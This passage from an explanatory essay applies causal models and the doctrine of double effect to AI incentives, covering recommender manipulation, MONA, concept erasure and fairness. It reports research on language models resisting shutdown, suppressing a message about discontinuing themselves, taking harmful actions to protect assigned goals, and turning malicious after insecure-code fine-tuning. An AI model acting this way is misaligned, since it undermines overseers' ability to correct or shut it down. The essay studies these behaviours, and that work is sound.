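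In this simulation, a user's tastes consist entirely of how much they like each of 10 topics. A real reader might keep the same interest in politics while acquiring a taste for more extreme political articles. If the model recorded only interest by topic, a recommender could still gain clicks from that change, even with interest in each topic held fixed.

### Side effects and stability

Removing an incentive makes an outcome safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays closed under random or even rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. The preferences in their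 own simulation are not stable.

They also describe how stability could fail in practice. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them. A system that simply recommends interesting content would then radicalize the user, even though it gains nothing from the change. One such example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable. Stability can only be a matter of degree, because some behaviour would always upset a manipulable state.

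The evidence for stability depends partly on how people change when left alone. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) assumes that without the platform's influence, a user's opinion drifts back towards an innate value. Some side effects would then fade on their own. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, nothing pulls preferences back. Designers would also choose different state baselines under the two assumptions. The rule in the simulation slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, whereas if users had innate opinions, the rule would need to move them back towards those opinions.

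Holding a variable fixed removes any reason to avoid side effects on it, as well as any reason to seek them. Suppose the agent in the ice-cream example could also cycle the long way, which earns 2 but startles the person into the river, and suppose the designers subtract 11 whenever the person is in the river. With the person's position held at "path", the penalty never applies in the agent's calculation. Cycling scores 2 and walking scores 1, so the agent cycles, although the real total for cycling is −9. A penalty on the act of cycling would still work, because it doesn't depend on the person's position.

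In terms of double effect, such an agent does not use the person's fall as a means, but it also does not weigh the fall against the good the agent does. Mangan's fourth condition, proportionality, requires that weighing. A path-specific objective therefore implements only part of the doctrine, and the designers have to deal with foreseen harms in some other way. For this purpose, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proposes the separate concept of an impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether the influence is useful to the agent or only a side effect.

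### Variables that change together

Armstrong and Gorman describe a different problem, which arises even when the designers have chosen a sensible variable to hold fixed. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with opponents in order to sell expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy weapon may overrate that weapon and buy it. The designers hold the player's ranking of the weapons fixed to remove the incentive to mislead players.

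This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is equally good. Whichever sword the opponent carries, the player learns the same thing about the game, that swords are useful. Only the ranking of the two swords differs. With that ranking held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by arranging a match against an opponent who carries the flashy one.

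Now replace the flashy sword with an equally good but flashy mace. A player who loses to it overrates maces and also learns how to use one. In the data, knowledge of maces and a high opinion of them always come together. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they rank it highly. With the ranking held fixed, the system predicts that they will buy the longsword, and the restriction works.
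- Players buy the mace because they know how to use it. With the ranking held fixed, the system still predicts that they will buy the mace, so it keeps arranging the misleading matches.

The system's data include no player who knows about maces but kept the original ranking, so they cannot determine which prediction is right. The two explanations differ over which variable produces the useful effect, as do the chain and fork models of the bombing raid. A modeller chose between the models of the raid, but this system may learn either explanation, and its designers may not know which.

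More data may not help much, because players with the missing combination are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. A system that learned from such people would choose everyone's opponents based on how an artist behaves.

Everitt replied in the comments that the lack of a control incentive does not rule out side effects, particularly on a variable correlated with the agent's utility. He and his colleagues had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clear. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace example supports him. The system still chooses the match that misleads the player, and it does so to make the sale, but it attributes the sale to the player's knowledge instead of the player's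 ranking.

One could also hold the player's knowledge fixed. Holtman points out that one can keep finding variables between the match and the purchase and hold each of them fixed too. Each variable held fixed makes the system worse at selling, and he remarks that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to do this. Expanding an arrow into further variables need not change the model's predictions, so he treats the number of variables on a path as a choice about the level of detail. That choice also determines which variables can be held fixed.

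### Cutting the paths somewhere else

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to supply the causal diagram and its variables, and that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". Designers also have to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when it consists of beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. Taylor had also expected that the channel to ignore would be hard to define in any practical application. Some recent work uses related ideas without dividing the state into delicate and robust parts.

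*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", makes the division between one step and the next. Each action earns an immediate reward and an approval reward. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that the agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step but not on those of later steps, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has such incentives over all later steps as well. With MONA, designers therefore don't need to list what the agent might misuse in future.

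The designers still have to decide how much counts as one step. In the ice-cream example, barging and taking the short way are separate actions, so an agent that considers only the present step gains nothing by barging. If they combined the two into a single action, "barge through", the agent would earn 10 at once, and only a lack of approval could deter it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and try to remove any training signal that depends on consequences. Their system estimates the probability that statements are true. Its training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, not on what happens after anyone uses its predictions. The training therefore does not directly favor one effect on the world over another, whichever variables describe those effects.

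A predictor of this kind does not choose actions by itself. When it is part of a system that does, Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail. The guardrail estimates how much an output would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the output if the increase exceeds a threshold. The designers still have to specify the harm, but the guardrail works the same way whether that harm is a means or a side effect. It would block barging because the person will probably end up in the water, even if the fall does nothing to clear the path. A guardrail against civilian deaths would likewise treat the tactical bomber like the terror bomber, since both raids kill the same number of people.

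## Which variables may appear together in a causal model

Causal modelling has rules about which variables may appear in the same diagram. These rules were developed for cases like forest fires and heart disease, so they don't presuppose any view about double effect. If they permitted only one model of a craniotomy or a bombing raid, they could help settle what the surgeon or the bomber intends without anyone first having to judge the act.

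Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, doubt that any rules will be that strong. They argue that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions, but that no set of variables is uniquely correct. A critic can still object to a choice of variables by showing that it leads to wrong, misleading or incomplete predictions about interventions.

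### Combinations that have to be possible

The philosopher James Woodward and others have proposed a rule called independent fixability. As McDonald states it in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, the rule requires that every combination of values of a model's variables be possible.

Without this requirement, some interventions make no sense. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says "hello" loudly. Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" describes an impossible situation. Martha logically cannot say "hello" loudly without saying it, but saying it does not cause her to say it loudly.

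Halpern and Hitchcock add that the values of a single variable should exclude one another. This counts against the merged model of the bombing raid, in which one variable had the values "unharmed", "staged" and "dead". A gas leak could kill the townspeople while actors were lying in the street, so "staged" and "dead" can both be true. Adding a fourth value, "staged and dead", would make the values mutually exclusive, but the four values would then be the combinations of two yes-or-no variables, and there was no reason to merge those variables.

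Variables also have presuppositions. If a variable records whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on, both values presuppose that he was born, so the model cannot treat his birth as a cause of his death. A variable for whether a child lives or dies presupposes that there is a child. To ask whether a surgeon would have removed an empty womb in the same way, the modeller must add a third value, "no child".

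Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding a variable to a causal model matters when it changes the pattern of paths. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only the two throws and the shattering, both throws have the same role. Adding variables for whether each rock hits distinguishes the throws by creating a new path, on which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's.

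Adding injuries to the model of the raid can have a similar effect, because it may reveal a path from the bombs to the appearance of death that bypasses death. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, concludes that a model needs variables describing the mechanism, particularly if there is more than one mechanism. Someone who leaves the injuries out therefore needs to explain why. But Halpern also warns that modellers can abuse their freedom to choose variables, and that a story does not make explicit which ones to use.

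### A living child with a crushed skull

Independent fixability seems to offer a way to decide whether the craniotomy surgeon intends the child's death. One variable represents whether the skull is crushed, and another represents whether the child dies. A child with an intact skull can live or die, and a child with a crushed skull can die. It is disputed whether a child with a crushed skull can live.

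1. If that combination is possible, the two variables may share a model. The death lies on a side branch, and the surgeon does not intend it.
2. If the combination is medically impossible, the modeller has to merge the variables. The merged variable lies on the path to the mother's survival, so the surgeon intends the death.
3. But before the child is viable, a removed womb and a living child are medically impossible too. The same standard merges those variables, and the hysterectomy surgeon also intends the death.

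So on either standard, the two operations get the same verdict, while traditional moralists want different ones. This argument needs testing because the whole argument depends on what "possible" means.

One reply is that medical impossibility is the wrong kind of impossibility to exclude a combination. McDonald quotes Woodward's list of the relations that can do so: definitions, logic, mathematics, parts and wholes, and supervenience. (One thing supervenes on another if it cannot differ unless the other does.) Ordinary causal laws are not on the list. If they were, no model could include both a cause and an effect that it always produces. On this reading, both surgeons' models are forks and neither surgeon intends the death. The reply rejects step 2 but still gives the same verdict on both operations.

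A traditional moralist could instead appeal to constitution, as FitzPatrick does, and argue that a crushed skull partly constitutes the child's death while a removed womb does not. But whether a child is alive supervenes on the state of its whole body, and the shape of its skull is only a small part of that state.

"Brain destroyed" would be a better choice of variable. Many countries let doctors declare death when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. If that is what death is, it is impossible by definition for the child to be alive with its brain destroyed, but not for the child to be alive with the womb removed. The two operations then differ as the tradition says they do. The critic will answer that the surgeon needs the skull emptied, not the brain destroyed, and that a brain could in principle go on working elsewhere. This is medically absurd, but independent fixability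 does not rule it out.

The strongest reply comes from McDonald's own discussion of possibility, which uses the example of a train that can take the left or the right track. If there is only one train, it cannot occupy both tracks, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" cannot be separate variables. If there could have been a second train, they can be separate. What counts as possible therefore depends on which features of the situation the modeller allows to vary, which McDonald calls a modal profile.

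Suppose a modeller lets the circumstances vary but not the way bodies respond to injury. A child can survive a hysterectomy if it is done late in pregnancy, and the people beside the factory could have survived the tactical raid by being out of town. But a child cannot survive a craniotomy at any stage of pregnancy, and no change of circumstances saves people whom bombs have blown apart. This choice therefore separates the deaths from the means in the hysterectomy and the tactical raid, merges them in the craniotomy and the terror raid, and gives the traditional verdict in all four cases.

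This profile has drawbacks, however. If no body can survive absorbing a grenade blast, the profile implies that the soldier who throws himself on the grenade intends his own death. It also implies that Johnston's attackers, who need only an explosion over a populated area, do not intend the residents' deaths, because the residents could have been elsewhere. The profile excludes some combinations for causal reasons, which Woodward's list does not allow, and nothing in causal modelling singles it out as the correct one. McDonald leaves open whether any modal profile is correct, and even whether some are wrong.

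One can also drop the requirement that variables be independently fixable. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock 2023) allows related variables to appear in the same model if the modeller states how they are related. In the paper's example, a patient's temperature appears in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the constraint F = 1.8C + 32, and the patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. To produce heatstroke by setting Fahrenheit to 104, the modeller must also disconnect Celsius from its usual cause, so that the constraint makes it 40. Otherwise, the equation for Celsius still gives the old temperature.

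For the craniotomy, the constraint would be that a child with a crushed skull is dead. If we hold the death at "no" and disconnect the skull from the operation, the skull must stay intact, so operating gains the surgeon nothing. But a similar constraint on the womb has the same effect in the hysterectomy. The modeller's choice of constraints raises the same question about what is possible.

### Ambiguous interventions

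Two variables that can vary independently may still be unsuitable because one of them is too coarse. The standard example is total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) describes experiments that put patients on diets to raise or lower it. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite.

Total cholesterol consists mainly of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total is just the sum of the two and that the percentage risk of heart disease is

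```
risk = 10 + (LDL − HDL) / 10
```

A patient starts with an HDL of 50 and an LDL of 100. There are many ways to raise the total from 150 to 200.

| Change | HDL | LDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 150 | 15% |
| Raise LDL only | 50 | 150 | 200 | 20% |
| Raise both equally | 75 | 125 | 200 | 15% |
| Raise HDL only | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10% |

"Set total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no definite effect on the risk. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, follows Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines in calling such an intervention ambiguous. The ambiguity remains even in a trial with no random error and no hidden common causes.

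In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward excludes ambiguous interventions by requiring that all or almost all the detailed states that realize a given value of the coarse variable have the same effect on the outcome. The temperature of a gas meets this condition for the gas's pressure, since it hardly matters which arrangement of molecules produces that temperature.

When the outcome is an agent's utility, all the fine states merged into one value must affect the utility alike. In symbols, if the fine states x₁ and x₂ both count as the coarse value z, then

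```
E[U | do(x₁)] = E[U | do(x₂)]
```

where "do" marks an intervention. The equation has to hold whatever the values of the other variables in the model.

"No deaths" fails this condition in the bombing raid if the model leaves out injuries. After the bombs fall, there might be no deaths because nobody was hurt, or because doctors are keeping everyone alive but motionless. Bombing is worth −1 to the agent in the first situation and 9 in the second, where the enemy still sees what look like corpses. Holding deaths at "none" is therefore as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol to 200. This is a reason to hold injuries fixed instead, whatever one's moral view of the raid.

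Whether a variable meets this condition depends on the outcome being studied. Dong points out that total cholesterol might be unambiguous for some other effect on health. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a stuck door that opens only if its owner gives it a solid push. A variable that records only whether he pushed hard is enough to predict whether the door opens. If the house also has an alarm that goes off at any push, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push.

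This limits how much the condition helps designers. The enemy surrenders whether the civilians are dead or only pretending to be, so a variable for whether they look dead can safely merge those two states as far as the surrender is concerned. The actions still have different costs, but those costs don't pass through the variable. Yet holding that variable fixed rules out the harmless plan of staging the deaths. If the merged states must also be alike for the civilians, someone has to specify which differences matter to them.

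### Abstraction and proportionality

Computer scientists have extended this condition from single variables to whole models. Suppose a map translates the states of a detailed model into those of a coarse one. One can intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. If the two procedures always give the same result, the coarse model is a causally consistent abstraction of the detailed one.

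*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Changing an object from crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing it from red to blue, so a model with only "red" and "blue" is a consistent abstraction of one with every shade.

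The chain model of the raid, in which death produces the appearance of death, is not a consistent abstraction of the fork model. With deaths held at "none", bombing is worth 9 in the fork but −1 in the chain. If the chain uses "fatally injured" in place of death, the two models agree, as long as the interventions considered don't separate the injuries from the deaths.

Rubenstein and colleagues define consistency relative to a chosen set of interventions, so a modeller could leave those out. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give stricter definitions, in which the map between states determines which interventions count, though the modeller still has to choose the map.

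Yablo used examples like the bird to argue that a cause should be proportional to its effect, that is, include what the effect requires and little else. "Crimson" is too specific to explain the pecking and "coloured" is too general, while "red" is about right. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* presents Woodward's version as a criterion for choosing how fine-grained a variable should be, given an effect.

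Proportionality supports Bennett's side of the dispute about seeming deaths. The enemy would surrender to any convincing appearance of slaughter, so citing actual deaths is more specific than the explanation requires, roughly as citing crimson is when a bird pecks at anything red. But Delaney could accept that the appearance best explains the surrender and still hold that the deaths were also a means, since the bomber produced the appearance by killing people. Similarly, a bird that pecks at anything red still has to peck at a particular shade.

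In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) doubts that proportionality can select the right level. She argues that Woodward's theory has no effective constraints on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or supports ones that are too abstract. In the raid, the most proportional cause of the surrender might be "something happens that makes the enemy surrender", which is useless as an explanation or as a variable to hold fixed. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulates proportionality to answer criticisms of earlier versions. Even a successful version would match the cause to the surrender and not to the harm.

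### Sex and race as variables

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have had a very similar argument. Mossé and colleagues note that tests for discrimination are often path-specific, meaning that only effects along certain paths from race or sex to a decision count as discriminatory. For example, an applicant's sex might influence her university admission both directly and through the department she applies to. A designer who objects only to the direct influence can remove it by calculating every decision with sex held at the same value on that path. Farquhar and colleagues use the same method to remove an agent's incentives.

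Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that causal diagrams with arrows from sex to its supposed effects misdescribe what sex is. Using such a diagram means assuming that features keep their meaning when one intervenes on others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that some of these supposed effects partly constitute the social category of sex, so a causal arrow misrepresents the relation.

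The same objection applies to race. In one experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If names and schools partly make up race as a social category, one cannot change an applicant's race while holding fixed the name "Jamal" or a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, without also changing what the name or degree signifies. Race and names would then break the rule of independent fixability.

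Mossé and colleagues discuss a legal case that shows what is at stake. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. Simplified to two sexes and two kinds of attraction, the employer's policy was this:

| Employee | Attracted to | Same-sex attraction? | Fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Yes |
| Woman | Men | No | No |
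| Man | Women | No | No |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Yes |

The majority held attraction to men fixed. A woman attracted to men would have kept her job, so the man lost his because of his sex. The dissenters held same-sex attraction fixed. A woman attracted to women would have lost her job too, so in their view sex made no difference.

Sex, attraction to men, and same-sex attraction cannot all appear in the same model, because any two of them determine the third. But sex and attraction to men can vary independently, and so can sex and same-sex attraction. The requirement that variables be independently fixable therefore allows both the majority's model and the dissenters', although the two models lead to opposite verdicts.

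Defenders of causal models have answered the constitution objection in several ways. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin replace race with other people's perception of it. Mossé and colleagues reply that the perception of race is just as bound up with the perception of names and schools. Naftali Weinberger treats names as signals of race, not parts of it, so that an experimenter can change them separately. That works for names alone, but Mossé and colleagues point out that schools, wealth and social position would also have to be signals. Treating them all as signals amounts to rejecting the view of race that prompted the objection.

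Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can change. Mossé and colleagues develop this idea by putting race in a coarse model and its constituents in a detailed one, with a map between them. Variables then have to be independently fixable within each model, but not across the two. Nobody can change a person's race without changing any of its constituents, but this is no more a problem than the fact that nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. Woodward (2011) likewise argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that philosophers make mistakes about what to hold fixed when one property supervenes on others.

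This is a good answer to the claim that causal models cannot represent constitution. It also gives FitzPatrick an alternative to merging the injuries and the deaths in the terror raid. A detailed model could describe the damage to people's bodies, and a coarse one could record only whether they were killed.

The modeller has to decide which variables to include in the causal model, and so whether the loss of the womb is part of the child's being killed or a cause of it. Mossé and colleagues face the same question about clothes and make-up when an experimenter compares male and female job applicants, and they say that it is partly normative. Their framework requires people to state their answer openly, so that others can challenge it. This is useful, but it doesn't supply a neutral test of closeness.

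### The closeness cases under these rules

Independent fixability is more decisive in some closeness cases than in others. A "no" in the table indicates that the means and the death have to be one variable, so an agent who intends the means also intends the death.

| Case | Means | Can the means occur without the death? |
|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | The mammal in your sights dies | No |
| Cave, man blown apart | His body is in pieces | No |
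| Cave, man blown out whole | His body leaves the exit | Yes |
| Johnston's attackers | A bomb explodes over the town | Only if the residents could have been elsewhere |
| Tactical raid | A bomb explodes at the factory | Only if the neighbours could have been elsewhere |
| Hysterectomy | The womb is removed | Only if the stage of pregnancy or medicine could differ |
| Craniotomy | The skull is crushed | Only if medicine or biology could differ |
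| Terror raid | People have injuries that make them look dead | Only if they could survive the injuries |

The zookeeper case is the clearest success. Once you are aiming at him, the death of that mammal and the death of that man cannot occur without each other, so a model may not include a variable for each. The same reasoning rules out the bomber's claim that he wants only to rearrange some molecules, since the state of a person's body supervenes on its molecules. Foot's cavers also lose their first plea, as long as the blast clears the exit by blowing the man to pieces. If it pushes him out whole and kills him on the way, they keep their second plea.

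Under either standard, the answer is the same for Johnston's attackers and the tactical bomber, because in both cases it depends on whether people might have been somewhere else. A defender of double effect therefore cannot use this rule to condemn the attackers and excuse the bomber.

For the last three cases, several models remain admissible. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the dispute over whether a push and a hard push are one event or two as a pseudoproblem, and would ask instead which variables correctly describe the effects of interventions. Their question is less helpful here, because nobody can perform the intervention that would distinguish the models of the craniotomy. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, would justify variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. There are no available data on a child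 who survived a craniotomy, which may be a practical reason to use a single variable for the crushed skull and the death. But there are also no data on a child who survived the removal of the womb months before viability, so the same reason would support a single variable for the hysterectomy and the death.

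## When the system learns its own variables

In the examples so far, a person drew the diagram and chose its variables. A trained system divides its surroundings into variables of its own, and its designers may not know what they are. Its intentions, if it has any, then depend on a model that nobody wrote down.

The division matters even for a human agent. In the earlier example, Louis loses control of his car and unknowingly runs over the uncle he is on his way to murder. In a variant, he keeps control of the car and sees the pedestrian, still not knowing it is his uncle, but decides not to brake because stopping would make him late.

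```
Louis's model:  not braking → on time → uncle dies → utility
                not braking → pedestrian dies

The facts:      not braking → uncle dies → utility
```

In Louis's model, no path to his utility runs through the pedestrian's death, so by the path theorem he cannot intend it. An observer who used the other diagram might conclude that he meant to kill the man he hit. The observer's diagram does better on independent fixability, since the pedestrian and the uncle are one man and cannot die separately. But Louis doesn't know that, so merging the two variables misrepresents his reasons. A rule that picks good variables for describing what happened can therefore pick the wrong ones for describing what the agent intended.

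The mismatch can also go the other way. Designers may think of a fatal injury as a single thing while their agent predicts injuries and deaths separately, as in the fork model of the bombing raid. If the designers hold only the prediction of death fixed, the agent can still gain from the injuries.

### Telling GPT-4 that an outcome is guaranteed

Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural test to GPT-4 in plain English. They gave it a request, then repeated the request with an added sentence saying that some outcome had already happened or was going to happen. If the meaning of the answer changed, they took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended that outcome.

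In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help with its first answer.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. The researchers also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then steered the conversation towards monkeys first and moved on once the user had said "monkey", so by this test the intermediate step was intended too.

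The last trial is more troublesome. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the extra sentence named it, much as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. If so, the sentence changed GPT-4's model of the task, and the test gives the wrong answer. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case it may have intended to instruct the user after all.

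On either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Someone who translates a text only to inform the reader can stop once the reader knows what it says, but has no new reason to refuse. The behavioural definition counts both changes, stopping and refusing, as evidence of intention.

Two more sentences could help show whether GPT-4 reacts to the description of the task or to the outcome. "This text explains how to make C-4" mentions the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome, while "I already know everything in this text" does the reverse. If GPT-4 refused only after the first, it was probably reacting to the description.

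Controls like these matter because a single sentence can easily redirect a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment with an agent choosing moves on a grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning and inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was the correct move. The agent's preferred move switched in every case where it had given its current choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The experiment also included a neutral sentence of similar form that named no move. A test of intention needs the same kind of control, even though news of an ambulance is less directive than being told the right answer.

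### Tests on later models

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran a much larger experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They placed 23 language models in 11 simulated settings where a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The strongest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, but the study has 628,653 samples, while the GPT-4 trials had only a handful of conversations.

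One of the 12 features they varied was whether the bad behaviour would achieve its apparent purpose. This is close to Bennett's question to the pilots, since it removes the outcome instead of guaranteeing it. A model that suppresses the message in order to survive should stop if suppressing it would not help it survive. But this feature had only small effects. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, had larger effects, and these went in the expected direction in 92% of the clear cases.

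Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent parts of the story. But they don't know whether the models formed the beliefs the set-up was meant to give them, and they often signalled that an action was futile more subtly than they signalled a threat or a conflict. A model that missed the signal would behave the same way whether or not it intended the outcome. This is the same problem as Louis's, except that the researchers' diagram takes the place of the facts.

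Stating the signal more emphatically would not entirely solve this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's beliefs change easily with context and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A sentence meant to change what the model expects may instead change which character it plays. It can also change which instruction the model treats as taking priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task.

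A test can also keep the outcomes fixed and change only how the choice is presented. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, choices between losing a goal and doing something harmful to keep it. They presented the same choices in eight ways, from a one-word answer to a simulated mailbox.

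Adding a fictional story made the model more inclined to refuse, but the ranking of conflicts by risk stayed largely the same. Asking it to act through a software tool instead of in free text raised the rate of harmful actions. Leaving the model to discover the conflict itself lowered the rate, mostly because it often never reached either option, so a low rate of harm in the mailbox is poor evidence that the model decided against harm.

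In separate questions, the researchers asked the model which goals were more important and which harms were more severe, and scored each goal and harm from its answers. When the model chose in one word, the difference between the two scores explained over half of the variation in its choices about new conflicts. This resembles the weighing in Mangan's fourth condition. But in every conflict the harm was a means of keeping the goal, so the experiment cannot show whether the model treats side effects differently from harms used as means.

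### Removing a learned concept

Designers might avoid these difficulties by finding the relevant concept inside the network and holding it fixed there. To find it, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), probes recovered the goal of a message's sender from all six models tested, yet three of the models failed to act on it. Testing whether a model uses a concept requires changing the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) does for attitudes to risk.

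Early attempts to remove a concept worked on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Subtracting the list for "she" from the list for "he" gives a gender direction. One method of removing bias set the component along this direction to zero for every supposedly neutral word. Another trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could discard.

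In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the information survived. They took the words most strongly associated with men or women before the treatment and tried to recover those associations afterwards. They sorted 1,000 of these words into two clusters by similarity, and also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Method | Clusters match gender, untreated | Clusters match gender, treated | Classifier correct, untreated | Classifier correct, treated |
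|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Concentrate gender in one number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After treatment, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A hiring program that used these embeddings could learn to treat such words alike. In the terms used for the bombing raid, the gender direction was too fine a variable to hold fixed, because gender could still affect the program's output through a word's neighbours.

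Later methods go under the name of concept erasure. The strictest goal, as defined in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), is

```
I(Z; A) = 0
```

where Z is the edited representation, A is the concept, and I is the mutual information between them, which is zero only if Z reveals nothing about A. Practical methods often aim for less. LEACE, a widely used one, guarantees only that no linear predictor can recover the concept, and a small neural network may still succeed where a linear predictor fails.

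Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, edited a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT to remove information about race or gender. On three datasets, even the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 12, 13 and 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested erasure on 13 language models and three concepts, while limiting the loss of accuracy on a second concept to be preserved. When that loss was limited to one point, nonlinear probes still predicted the erased concept with accuracy 18.3 points above chance after LEACE and 14.1 after INLP, another linear method. The margin was 4.3 points after Akbari and colleagues' method and 1.6 after the best version of the paper's new method, though the new method stayed within the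 limit in only 33 of 39 settings. With a five-point limit, the new method's average margin fell to zero, and it stayed within the limit in 38 settings.

Gender was the hardest concept to remove because the biographies in the dataset tie it closely to profession. The new method reduced gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models under a one-point limit, compared with 12 under a five-point limit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds the same trade-off in artificial data, where the researchers could control how closely two things were related. The erased concept stayed at chance throughout, but information entangled with it degraded as the link grew stronger, while unrelated information survived. This degradation results from holding fixed a variable that is too coarse.

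How much the two overlap depends partly on the network, so variables that are easy to separate in one network may be hard to separate in another. When Akbari and colleagues told the method which professions to preserve, they could remove gender from a DeepSeek model's representations with only a mild loss of information about profession. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the world.

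An average over the whole dataset can also hide leakage within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports tests for gender information within each profession. Most methods had met a strict limit on linear leakage overall but still left a good deal of gender information readable within professions.

A probe that finds a leak of this kind shows where an open path could run, but not that the network uses it. Avitan and colleagues caution that a concept may remain even when a probe fails to find it. Neither result shows what a system intends. Erasure hides a variable's present value from part of the network, whereas a path-specific objective ignores the agent's effect on the variable when scoring its actions. After erasure, a recommender that can't detect its users' politics may still score higher by changing them.

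### Fixing how much a model relies on a concept

Removing a concept may be unnecessary. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) consider models that learn something unwanted from further training on a narrow task. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram in which the people who assembled the data chose both the task and a malicious persona, so the two always appear together.

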